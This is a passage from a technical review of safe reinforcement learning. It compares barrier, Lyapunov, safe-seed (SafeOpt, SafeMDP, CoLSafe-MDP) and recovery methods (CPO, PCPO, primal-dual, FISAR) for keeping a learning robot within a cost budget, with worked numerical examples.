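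Estimating the barrier's gradient is even harder. The barrier contributes the term η∇C/slack, so a small error e in the estimated slack changes this term by roughly η∇C × e/slack². Averaging over n episodes shrinks e in proportion to 1/√n, so n must grow as 1/slack⁴ to keep the term's error the same. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a bound with this fourth power. If 100 episodes per update are enough at a slack of 3, a million are needed at 0.3 and ten billion at 0.03.

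The barrier pushes the policy away from the budget, and this might not take many updates. According to Usmanova and colleagues, the slack can at most double in one update, so it needs at least seven updates to grow from 0.03 to 3. But the first few updates need many episodes.

The starting policy's slack also limits how rough an answer the engineers can ask for. Ni and Kamgarpour's safety theorem requires the tolerance η to be no larger than that slack. Training takes on the order of 1/η² updates, and each update takes on the order of 1/η⁴ samples because the policy may end up within about η of the budget, so the total is on the order of 1/η⁶ samples. Starting with a tenth of the slack can therefore raise the bound by a factor of a million, even if the engineers would accept a mediocre policy.

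For an accuracy of ε, η is of the same size as ε, which explains the 1/ε⁶ in the paper's comparison with the leading method that is safe only on average. The paper attributes the extra factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration.

Both analyses of LB-SGD also need a condition on the shape of the feasible set. Wherever the policy is close to a budget, some direction must increase the slack at least at a fixed rate. Ni and Kamgarpour show by example that without this condition the policy can come within about e^(−1/η) of the budget. At η = 0.05 that is two billionths, and the fourth power makes the number of samples impractically large. Even when the condition holds, the distance that the theorem guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of budgets.

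These bounds describe how the need for data grows, but they are useless for predicting how much data a task will need. Ni and Kamgarpour discount future costs, so later steps count for less. With a common discount factor of 0.99, the remaining factors in their bound come to roughly 10²⁰ even on generous assumptions. LB-SGD stayed safe and found the best policy in their gridworld, a small task in which the agent moves between squares. IPO also stayed safe there, but only after they tuned its step size by hand. On a real machine, tuning requires trial runs, and a run with too large a step violates the safety constraints.

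### Spreading the spare budget over an episode

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses the starting policy more directly. It starts with a feasible baseline policy and calculates how far the next policy may depart from it in each state.

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as a system runs, such as the energy of a pendulum with friction. Chow and colleagues use one that limits the cost still to come. Writing L(x) for its value in state x, the conditions are

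L(starting state) ≤ d

cost in x + expected L(next state) ≤ L(x), for every state x

If a policy meets the second condition, each step's cost is at most the expected fall in L. The expected total cost of an episode is therefore at most the starting value of L, which is within the budget.

The baseline's own expected future cost meets both conditions, but it leaves no room for a new policy to take any extra risk. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance, ε, for every step that remains. If the allowance is the same in every state, the largest value that keeps L(starting state) within the budget is

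ε = (d − C(baseline)) / expected episode length

In a shorter version of the robot's task, episodes last 100 steps, the budget is still 25 contacts, and the baseline averages 15. The spare budget is 10 contacts, so the allowance is 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy may raise the expected number of future contacts by up to 0.1, calculated as if the baseline took over again from the next step.

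Suppose the baseline always detours around two boxes, and driving between them would add 0.5 contacts on average. The new policy is then allowed to drive between them up to 20% of the time. In each state, the learner solves a small linear program to find the action probabilities that earn the most reward within the allowance. A policy that used the full allowance at all 100 steps would average 25 contacts, which is exactly the budget.

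The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the learner calculates the allowance again. If the new policy averages 21 contacts, the allowance falls to 0.04. Chow and colleagues prove that if one policy in this sequence is feasible, so is the next, and that it performs at least as well. (They also consider uneven allowances. Making their sum as large as possible puts the entire spare budget on the state that the baseline visits least. If that state came up once in 100 episodes, its allowance would be 1,000 contacts and every other state's would be zero. Their neural-network versions use the even spread.)

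With a baseline that averages 60 contacts, the formula gives an allowance of (25 − 60)/100, or −0.35. Every action would have to lower the expected future cost by 0.35 compared with the baseline's choice. A policy that did this at all 100 steps would average 25 contacts, so the allowance has the right sign, unlike in the barrier formula. But the condition has no solution on an empty stretch of floor, where no action changes the future cost by that much. The exact version of the method rules out negative allowances from the start. No allowance works for this baseline, although an allowance of zero works for any feasible one.

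Chow and colleagues assume a feasible baseline "without loss of generality" and suggest the policy with the lowest possible cost as an example. This is reasonable for planning, where the program has a model of the environment and can compute that policy, but a learner without a model can't compute it.

The experiments include both cases. In a grid of 25 by 25 squares, the agent had to reach a destination while passing through a limited number of obstacles. When the program had a model of the environment, it started from the policy with the lowest cost. The method stayed within the limit and improved on this policy considerably, whether obstacles were rare or covered half the grid. When the agent had to learn from experience, training started from a randomised policy. Once a run had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe, but the guarantee did not apply before then. This is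 good evidence that the method preserves safety, though it comes from a single simulated task.

### Estimation error and poor starts

The Lyapunov guarantee assumes that the learner knows the expected future cost in every state. In the neural-network versions, a second network estimates this cost, and small errors add up over an episode. Suppose it underestimates the contacts added by each departure from the baseline by 0.05. Over 100 steps, the new policy could exceed its budget by 5 contacts. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the same spare budget of 10 would allow only 0.01 extra contacts per step, a fifth of the error, and the excess could reach 50. Chow and colleagues therefore claim safety during training for the neural-network version only if its estimates have low errors.

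LB-SGD handles this better because it measures its uncertainty and keeps a safety margin to account for it. Its guarantee must hold at every update, so the permitted chances of failure add up. For an overall risk of 1% over 10,000 updates with one constraint, the risk per update must be one in a million. This is practical because the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted risk per update shrinks.

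The limit M is harder to justify. If the engineers set it too low, the steps may be too long and the guarantee fails without warning. Ni and Kamgarpour derive a value that holds in any environment with bounded costs, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − discount factor)². That factor is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and a large M shortens every step.

A method can also keep every policy feasible and never find a good one. Chow and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best policy only if the baseline is already close to it. In the example with 100 steps and a spare budget of 10 contacts, if each step adds at most one contact, their condition allows the two policies to differ by no more than 0.0005 in the probability of any action, which would leave almost nothing to learn. They therefore rely on repeated updates, which have no such guarantee, although they report that the results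 are often near-optimal.

Repeated updates can get stuck short of the best feasible policy. Suppose the baseline has 1 contact to spare and passes two short cuts in each episode without taking either. Each would add 1 contact if the robot always took it, but the first saves 2 seconds and the second saves 10. The allowance is the same at both, so each update raises the probability of taking each short cut by the same amount. Both probabilities approach 50% as the spare budget runs out, and the robot saves about 6 seconds on average. The best feasible policy ignores the first short cut, always takes the second, and saves 10 seconds. To reach it, the robot would have to use the first short cut less, which loses time, before it could use the second more. The method never does this, because in each state it chooses whatever earns the most reward within the allowance.

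Barrier methods can get stuck too. For non-convex problems in general, Usmanova and colleagues prove only that LB-SGD reaches a policy that no small change would improve by much. For example, a two-legged robot with one adjustable setting, its speed, might be stable when it walks slowly or runs but fall over at speeds in between. A learner that starts at a walk and keeps every policy feasible can't reach a run in small steps. Usmanova and colleagues accept this limitation in return for speed. On a non-convex test problem with four parameters, LB-SGD took 0.3 seconds, compared with 63 seconds for a method that models the constraints statistically and searches for the global optimum.

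Ni and Kamgarpour prove that LB-SGD comes close to the best policy overall, but only under extra assumptions about the network. One requires, roughly, that the policy keeps trying different actions. They show that the usual networks for choosing among a fixed set of actions fail this requirement as the probability of one action approaches 1.

For this reason, standing still is a poor start for LB-SGD, although its slack of 25 permits long steps and accurate estimates. A better start might be to follow the untrained network in one step out of five and stand still in the others. If contacts fell in proportion, the robot would average about 12 per episode of 1,000 steps. It would have data to learn from and about half of its budget unused.

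## Growing a safe region from a small safe seed

Barrier and Lyapunov methods start from a complete policy, but other methods need only a safe seed, such as a few states or a single controller setting. The learner works outwards from the seed and adds a new point only when nearby measurements show that it must be safe too.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that repeatedly tries options from a finite list. Each option has an unknown safety score, where higher is safer, and the algorithm may only try options that score at least h. In the original version, this score is also the reward, so the algorithm looks for the option with the highest score. Later versions measure reward separately.

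Suppose the wheeled robot has to stop in front of a wall, and its engineers want to raise its cruising speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second. The score is the robot's distance from the wall in metres after it stops, and the threshold is 0. The engineers know that 0.2 m/s is safe, so that speed is the seed.

The learner first fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This statistical model predicts the score of every option, including untried ones, and gives each prediction a standard deviation that is larger for options farther from the measured ones. The learner uses these to compute a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each option x. With high probability, the true score lies between the two.

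Next, the learner certifies new options with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the score can change with distance. An untried option x′ is safe if some certified option x satisfies

l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

If the threshold is 0, L = 2, and several runs at 0.2 m/s give an interval from 0.6 to 1.0 metres for the score, then the score can't fall below 0 at any speed within 0.6/2 = 0.3 m/s of the tested one. The learner can therefore certify every speed up to 0.5 m/s.

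The learner then considers two kinds of certified option to measure next. Expanders would enlarge the certified set if their score were as high as the upper bound. For example, a score of 1.0 at 0.2 m/s would certify speeds up to 0.7 m/s, so 0.2 m/s is still an expander. Potential maximisers might still be the best option. The learner measures whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest interval.

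Measuring expanders matters because options at the edge of the certified set often look unrewarding. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the most promising certified option. On randomly generated functions, the simpler rule sometimes skipped low-scoring options at the edge and got stuck, and its average regret was higher than SafeOpt's.

The search usually ends before it reaches the true limit of safety. If the lower bound at 0.6 m/s never rises above 0.15, the learner can't use it to certify 0.7 m/s, which requires a bound of 0.2. Unless it can certify 0.7 from a slower speed, the learner never tries 0.7, even if it is safe. Sui and colleagues therefore prove only that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries nothing unsafe and finds nearly the best option it could certify from the seed.

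They also tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries to 126 electrode configurations. A standard algorithm without safety rules soon chose configurations below the threshold, while SafeOpt very rarely did. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), a modified SafeOpt tuned the controller of a flying quadrotor, starting from parameters known to be safe.

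### States that the learner must reach and leave

SafeOpt can try any certified option immediately, but a rover has to drive to a new patch of ground. Every patch on the way must be safe, and the rover must be able to leave again. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) simulated a rover on Martian terrain, and the rover quickly got stuck in a crater when it explored without safety rules.

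Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted SafeOpt to this setting in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes the learner knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. A state joins the safe set only if it passes SafeOpt's test, the rover can reach it in one move from the current set, and the rover can return to that set through states that also pass the test. The rover then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander and measures there.

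The seed must meet the same conditions, so the rover must be able to travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. A single safe state where the rover can stand still is enough. Standing still was a poor starting policy for the wheeled robot, but it is useful here because the smoothness assumption lets the robot apply what it learns on one patch of floor to the floor around it.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and had a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. When they removed the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. When they kept the return condition but removed the safety test, it drove over the crater's edge.

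The test supports the return condition better than it supports the safety theorem. If the term that measures the function's complexity is 1, the theorem's formula for a 1% chance of failure makes the first confidence interval extend at least 170 standard deviations on each side. The experiment used 1.4 standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues say they chose a less conservative value to show that safety is achievable in practice, and they also tuned the model's smoothness to the terrain.

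SafeMDP identifies safe states but doesn't maximise reward. SNO-MDP, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), adds a second phase in which the learner maximises reward within the set of states certified as safe. It can also stop exploring early, once the policy it predicts to be best stays within that set. On a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain, SafeMDP earned 34% of the reward available to an agent that knew the terrain and rewards in advance, and SNO-MDP earned more.

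### CoLSafe-MDP

The standard method for computing a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each state. Their program, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps a few running totals per state and updates only the states near each new measurement, so the time per update doesn't grow as measurements accumulate.

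The average can be wrong by up to Lλ, because the score can change by that much between a measured state and the state in question. Noise adds a second error, which shrinks with more data. The learner subtracts both errors from the average to get a lower bound, then applies the same tests for safety, reachability and return as SafeMDP.

It also keeps an optimistic set, computed from upper bounds, and ignores every state outside it because those states are almost certainly unsafe. In the first phase, it looks at the certified states from which one action leads to an uncertified state in the optimistic set, and visits the most uncertain of them. This phase ends when every interval in the certified set is narrow enough. In the second phase, it stays inside the certified set and maximises reward, using optimistic estimates where rewards are uncertain.

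The learner must start with a safe seed, the exact transitions, a Lipschitz constant that holds for both the safety score and the reward, and a limit on the noise. Unlike SNO-MDP, the method of Murali and colleagues does not need a separate limit on the complexity of the unknown functions.

In return, more data can improve the final policy's guaranteed accuracy only up to a point. The theorem allows a loss in total discounted reward of more than 2Lλ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The experiments use L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, which gives 16. If the highest reward per step is 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee permits a loss of about a sixth of that maximum.

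Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a random grid of 20 by 20 cells. Both stayed safe and found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations, but its computing time barely rose with their number, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. On Martian terrain, the results were:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
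| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time in the second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The number of certified states can't be right as it stands. The grid has 1,600 cells (40 by 40), and a sixth of them are unsafe, which leaves about 1,333 safe cells. Murali and colleagues don't explain the figure, so their claim to have found nearly three times as many safe states is unreliable. The comparison also uses the version of SNO-MDP that stops exploring early, which is supposed to certify fewer states.

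The saving in computing time is more convincing, since it follows from the design and appears in both tests. Whether it is worth the extra iterations depends on the machine. Less computing helps a rover with a weak processor, but every extra measurement may require more driving.

The Mars test also reuses the value of L from the random grid. If distance is measured in cells, this value means the slopes of neighbouring cells differ by less than 5 degrees. Murali and colleagues do not report checking whether the terrain, which lies around a crater, is this smooth. The test produced no violations, which is encouraging, but it covered only one piece of terrain.

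### Continuous control

The grid methods assume that the learner already has a model of where every action leads. For a racing car or a pendulum, this model is often the main thing the learner has to learn.

In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause published a method for systems with unknown dynamics. It starts with a policy that is safe only in a small region, such as a controller that keeps a pendulum upright only if it starts nearly upright. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its target. As Yang and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper on feasible zones, the method models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and uses a Lyapunov function to certify safety. If the function's value falls at every step from all states below a certain level, under every plausible model, a system that starts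 below that level stays below it. Data from inside the region narrow the range of plausible models, so the learner can improve the policy and certify a higher level.

Yang and colleagues ask how far this expansion can go. Their learner starts with an uncertain model that lists every state each action might lead to from each state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraint and whose possible outcomes all leave the agent with another action in the zone. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), finds the largest such zone and tries every action in it. It then uses a Lipschitz constant, L, to rule out some possible outcomes of other state-action pairs. For example, if an action takes a cart to position 5 and L is 1.73, the same action from a state one unit away must take it to within 1.73 units of position 5.

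By ruling out outcomes, the learner can enlarge the zone and then collect more data inside it. The process ends at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, where the learner can't enlarge the zone using its current model or improve the model using data from the zone. They also prove that some continuity assumption is necessary, because the learner collects data only inside the zone but must rule out outcomes outside it.

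In a simulated task with a position and a speed, SEE found the entire feasible zone in eight rounds. In a pendulum task, it stopped before finding the whole zone, either because no safe method could reach the rest or because the program only approximates the step that rules out outcomes. The setting also makes learning easier, since the dynamics have no randomness and each trial can start in any state.

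In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) return to a limit on expected cost and compare their algorithm, SBSRL, with ActSafe (Yarden As and co-workers, 2025). ActSafe spends its first episodes only gathering information, then switches to maximising reward. In principle, it evaluates each policy under the worst plausible model. According to Vignola and colleagues, computing that worst case is generally intractable, so ActSafe's implementation approximates it and loses the theoretical guarantee.

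SBSRL instead draws a finite number of possible models at random and requires the policy to stay within a slightly tightened budget in all of them. If it draws enough models, at least one is close to the truth with high probability. The policy must also gather a minimum amount of information in each episode. When no safe policy can gather that much, exploration ends and the learner keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward.

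ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER (the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) all need an approximate model and a policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the model allows. This assumption is stronger than assuming a safe seed of a few states, and it is close to the general condition for a safe first policy, with some slack added.

| Method | Known to be safe at the start | Other knowledge required |
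|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | At least one option | Lipschitz constant, and a limit on the function's complexity |
| SafeMDP and SNO-MDP | One or more states, with safe paths between them | Exact transitions, Lipschitz constant, and a limit on complexity |
| CoLSafe-MDP | One or more states | Exact transitions and Lipschitz constant |
| Berkenkamp and co-workers | A policy, in a small region | A Lyapunov function and limits on how the dynamics vary |
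| SEE | A non-empty feasible zone | The constraint, all possible outcomes of each action, and a Lipschitz constant |
| ActSafe | A policy, under all plausible dynamics | A model with reliable error bounds |
| SBSRL | A policy with some slack, under all plausible dynamics | An approximate model and a limit on its error |

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres. They trained the first model and policy on recorded drives, then let the car learn on the track. Over three runs, the car improved on its first policy and kept the energy lost in collisions within the safety limit. A version that relied on the average prediction instead of checking every model lost more energy in collisions.

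### When the seed is too small, wrong or cut off

A safe seed can be too small to grow. In the task with a position and a speed, Yang and colleagues varied how much of the exact dynamics they gave SEE at the start. Given the outcome of only one action in one state, SEE found 0.04% of the feasible zone and stopped. Given the outcomes within a radius of 1, it found 0.44%. Widening the radius for states to 2 let it find the whole zone.

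If a seed is unsafe, the learner violates the safety constraint the first time it tries it. In SafeOpt, with high probability, the learner never uses an unsafe seed to certify a neighbour as safe, because the seed's true score is below the threshold. But the learner may keep measuring the seed until the upper bound on its score also falls below the threshold. If that was the only seed, the learner then has no options left to try.

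Safety can also change after the engineers choose the seed. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* that a shrinking safe region may leave the agent with no safe action.

Even a correct seed may be cut off from the best option. The two-legged robot that is stable when walking or running, but not at speeds in between, would get stuck at a walk here too. If L = 2 is correct, a score of 0.6 means the nearest unsafe speed is at least 0.3 away, so the certified range always ends before the unsafe gap, however many measurements the learner takes. Yang and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the region connected to the start.

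A larger seed can let an algorithm reach a separate safe region if the unknown function has a simple enough form. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents such an algorithm, which relies on stronger assumptions about the seed. If the constraint is linear, for example, the number of seed points need only grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, because measurements in enough directions determine a linear function everywhere, including beyond an unsafe gap.

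### Misjudging the Lipschitz constant

If L is too low, the learner can certify unsafe points. Suppose the true constant in the speed example is 4 instead of 2. The score could then fall from 0.6 to −0.6 over a distance of 0.3, and the robot would hit the wall at a speed the learner had certified as safe.

Setting L high is safe but can stop exploration almost completely. In SEE's test, the true value of L was 1.73. With L set to 1.9, the algorithm still found the whole feasible zone, but with L set to 2.0, an overestimate of 16%, it found only about 1% of the zone.

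Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate of the constant L and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because two measurements can give a lower bound on L, but no finite number of them can rule out a larger value elsewhere. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the constant is typically unknown, and worst-case values are usually so large that the safe region can't expand.

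Several versions of SafeOpt, including the one for quadrotors, therefore certify options directly from the Gaussian process's lower bound, as does *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Doing so removes L from the safety test, but the lower bound is only reliable if the model's smoothness settings are right, so engineers still have to assume how quickly safety can change.

### The cost of many dimensions

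SafeOpt compares all the options in a finite list, and ten values for each of six settings make a million options. Each certificate also covers a smaller share of the space as the number of settings grows. A radius of 0.3 around the centre covers 60% of a line of length 1, 28% of a unit square and 0.4% of a six-dimensional unit cube.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) avoids this by searching along one line at a time. The certified set on a line is an interval, and only its two endpoints can be expanders, so SafeOpt is easy to run. However, each search covers only one direction.

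SBSRL needs no grid, but its theorem may require a very large number of models. The race car's program receives 45 numbers at each step. For that many dimensions, with a 5% chance of failure and a model error bound of 1, the formula requires at least 18 billion models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. On the car they used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the evidence that the car learned safely is the three runs on the track.

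## Starting with an infeasible policy and recovering during training

Barrier and Lyapunov methods need a safe policy, and SafeOpt and its successors need a safe seed. Engineers who have neither can let the learner exceed the safety limit at first and reduce the violations during training. This gives up safe exploration, but training can start from any policy, including an untrained network.

### Phase I

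Many optimisation algorithms also need a feasible starting point, and there is a standard textbook procedure for finding one. Phase I minimises the constraint violation, regardless of the objective. Once the violation is zero, Phase II starts from that point and optimises the objective. If the problem is convex, Phase I either finds a feasible point or shows that there isn't one.

In reinforcement learning, Phase I means training on cost alone until the policy meets the budget. The wheeled robot's untrained network averages 60 contacts per episode against a budget of 25. The learner would first adjust the network to reduce contacts, ignoring the goals, and then switch to a method such as LB-SGD, which keeps a policy within the budget if it starts there.

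The engineers have to choose when to switch to LB-SGD. If they switch at 24.97 contacts, LB-SGD starts with a slack of 0.03 and needs very large batches of episodes. If they wait until the cost stops falling, the robot will probably be standing still. A target of about 22 would avoid both problems.

Phase I loses two advantages in reinforcement learning. An optimisation program can calculate the violation at a point, but a learner can measure it only by running the policy and committing violations. The guarantee for convex problems also doesn't cover neural networks, so the violation may stop falling before the policy becomes feasible.

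### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, combine the two phases in one algorithm, CPO. At each update, the learner looks for the best new policy within a trust region, which limits how far the new policy may differ from the current one. It measures the difference by the KL divergence, which grows as the two policies give the same actions more different probabilities. In a small trust region, the learner can treat reward and cost as roughly linear in the change x to the network's weights, so it solves

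maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c is the excess cost, C(π) − d, which is the negative of the slack. The matrix H converts a change in the weights into a KL divergence, and δ is the size of the trust region.

For an infeasible policy, c is positive, and the problem has a solution only if some step within the trust region lowers the cost by at least c. The largest reduction that the linear model predicts is √(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b measures how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. The learner therefore checks whether

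c ≤ √(2δs)

If this holds, it makes the ordinary update. Otherwise it takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest and ignores reward. After either kind of step, a line search shortens the change if the data contradict the linear model. (The appendix of the paper leaves out the factor ½ in the trust region, so the test there has δ in place of 2δ.)

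For the robot, c is 35. With δ = 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used, and s = 400, one update can lower the cost by at most √8, or about 2.8 contacts. The first 12 updates are recovery steps and reduce the excess to about 1.1. The 13th passes the test, so it can meet the budget and use the rest of the trust region to raise reward. This assumes the linear model holds and s stays at 400. If s fell to 100, each step would lower the cost by half as much.

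Achiam and colleagues' theory assumes a feasible first policy, and they added the recovery step for policies that later exceed the budget because of approximation error. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) uses the same step on the grounds that the trust region keeps updates small, which makes a feasible policy easy to recover. This is reasonable for a policy that is slightly over the budget, but small updates make recovery slow for one that starts 35 contacts over.

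CPO may nevertheless have recovered from a bad start in one of its first experiments, on the Point Gather task. The limit was 0.1 bombs, as in the later IPO experiment, so an untrained policy would probably have started well above it. CPO ended almost exactly at the limit.

Other papers have changed the recovery step. For tasks where the constraint limits the long-run average cost, *ACPO* (2023) adds the reward gradient to the step. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same algorithm and explains that the aim is to recover without giving up too much reward. The change slows recovery, since CPO's step already gives the largest reduction in cost that the linear model allows.

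*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, which limits both the average cost of an episode and how often that cost may be high. If the learner can't bring the average within its limit in one update, it minimises the average. If it can do that but can't satisfy the stricter constraint, it gets as close as it can while keeping the average within its limit. It pursues reward only when it can satisfy both. The paper notes that none of these updates is guaranteed to satisfy the stricter constraint.

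### The worst case after a CPO update

The linear model can be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues bound the damage. After an ordinary update,

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. To find ε, let the new policy choose one action and the old policy take over afterwards, and calculate how much this changes the expected future cost in each state. The largest change, up or down, is ε.

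With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε. If the new policy changes the expected future cost by one contact in some state, the bound permits about 1,400 contacts over the budget of 25. But a robot that makes at most one contact per step can't have a discounted total above 100, so the bound adds no information unless ε is below about 0.05. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the term four times as large.

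The same error term applies to recovery steps, so a step that should remove 2.8 contacts is certain to lower the cost only if ε is below about 0.002. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that approximation errors can make either kind of update violate the constraints.

These are worst cases, and CPO did much better in practice. Achiam and colleagues report that it approximately enforced the constraint in every task they tried, including one with a simulated humanoid. But the evidence for CPO's safety comes from these experiments, because the bound is too loose to support it.

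### Projection and switching

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), which Tsung-Yen Yang and co-workers published in 2020, separates reward and cost within each update. The learner first takes a trust-region step x₁ for reward alone. It then moves to the nearest policy that the linear model predicts to be within budget, which gives a total change of

x = x₁ − max(0, (c + bᵀx₁)/s) H⁻¹b

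PCPO needs no separate recovery rule, because this formula gives a step from any policy as long as s is positive. But from a bad start, the step may be far too long. If the reward step raises the robot's excess from 35 to 36, the projection is sized to remove all 36 contacts at once. With s = 400, this requires a KL divergence of about 1.6, or 160 times the trust-region limit. The linear model is unlikely to be accurate at that distance.

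CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published in 2021, uses a simpler rule. If the estimated cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the learner takes a step that raises reward. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers cost. Training can start from any policy. The robot would begin with cost steps only, which is Phase I, and then switch between the two kinds of step near the budget. Reward steps don't account for cost, so they can push the policy back over the budget, and the tolerance lets some violation remain.

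### Multipliers and penalties

Primal-dual methods also accept any starting policy. Their weight on cost, ν, is called a Lagrange multiplier, and they adjust it after each update:

ν becomes max(0, ν + η × (C(π) − d))

where η is a learning rate. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a method of this kind, starting ν at 0 and setting η to 0.01.

Starting with an infeasible policy can push the multiplier ν too high. At 35 contacts over budget, the robot's ν rises by 0.35 per update. Suppose the number of contacts stays the same for three updates, until ν passes 1, and then falls by 2.8 per update. When the policy reaches the budget, ν is about 3.4. If the right value is 1, the robot will be too cautious. If it then stays 5 contacts under budget, ν falls by only 0.05 per update and takes nearly 50 updates to return to 1.

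The starting value of ν is also hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried 1,000 in the simplest tasks, which ensured that the policies met the constraint but could greatly reduce reward. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) tested starting values of 0 and 4 on a simulated vehicle whose first policy was safe. Only 27% of the policies during training were safe when ν started at 0, compared with 85% when it started at 4. A feasible start is therefore of limited use to a primal-dual method, because training may soon leave the feasible set.

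Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel tried to reduce these swings in 2020 by borrowing the PID controller from engineering. Their multiplier responds to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to its sum over past updates.

P3O, which Linrui Zhang and co-workers published in 2022, replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess alone:

maximise R(π) − κ × max(0, C(π) − d)

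The penalty is zero while the cost is within the budget and always pushes the cost down when it is over. It therefore works from an infeasible start, where IPO's logarithm is undefined. If κ is at least as large as the multiplier at the best feasible policy, that policy is also the best solution of the penalised problem.

This result applies to the final policy, and κ may need to be larger while the policy is still infeasible. If one more contact adds 0.1 to the robot's reward near the budget, κ = 0.2 is enough to keep it there. But if faster driving at 60 contacts adds 0.3 for each extra contact, a learner with κ = 0.2 gains by hitting more hazards, and the number of contacts rises.

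### Making the excess shrink at every update

Sun, Kim and How, in *FISAR*, place a condition on the update itself. If v is the direction in which the weights move, it must satisfy

bᵀv ≤ −αc

for each constraint, where α is a positive constant. The learner then adds βv to the weights, where β is a small learning rate. The experiments use α = 20 and β = 0.001, so each update must remove at least 2% of the excess, as far as the linear model is accurate. At that rate, the robot's excess falls from 35 contacts to 1 in about 176 updates.

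For a feasible policy, c is negative, and the same condition lets the learner use at most 2% of its slack in one update. A policy that enters the feasible set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance. If a policy starts outside the set, its excess may approach zero without ever reaching it. Engineers can avoid this by setting the budget slightly lower. If they lowered it from 25 to 24, the robot would be below 25 after about 180 updates.

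To choose v, Sun, Kim and How train a second neural network to propose updates, then use a projection to change each proposal so that it meets the condition. They repeatedly start new policies from random weights and run them to train this second network. On a real robot, this would cause violations before the training run covered by the guarantee began.

FISAR was tested on a simulated particle that had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. Across five runs, FISAR's constraint violation fell almost steadily to an acceptable level. CPO's was much noisier, and a primal-dual version of PPO never satisfied the constraints. These results support the theory, but the task is very small.

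Mestres and colleagues use a similar condition in their algorithm, RL-SGF, and allow for curvature as well. Each update solves

minimise −gᵀx + |x|²/(2h) subject to αhc + bᵀx + |x|²/(2h) ≤ 0

where h is a step size. If h is small enough for the curvature of the problem, the new excess is at most (1 − αh) times the old one. The squared term in the constraint is what makes this hold for a step of finite length.

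A feasible policy always has a valid update, because leaving the weights unchanged satisfies the constraint. An infeasible policy has a valid update only if its excess is at most |b|²/(2α), where b is the cost gradient. With α = 1 and an excess of 35, the gradient's length must be at least 8.4. Mestres and colleagues also prove that, given enough episodes, the next policy is safe with high probability if the current one is safe or only slightly unsafe. The theorem's condition becomes harder to meet as the excess grows, so it doesn't guarantee recovery from an arbitrary starting policy.

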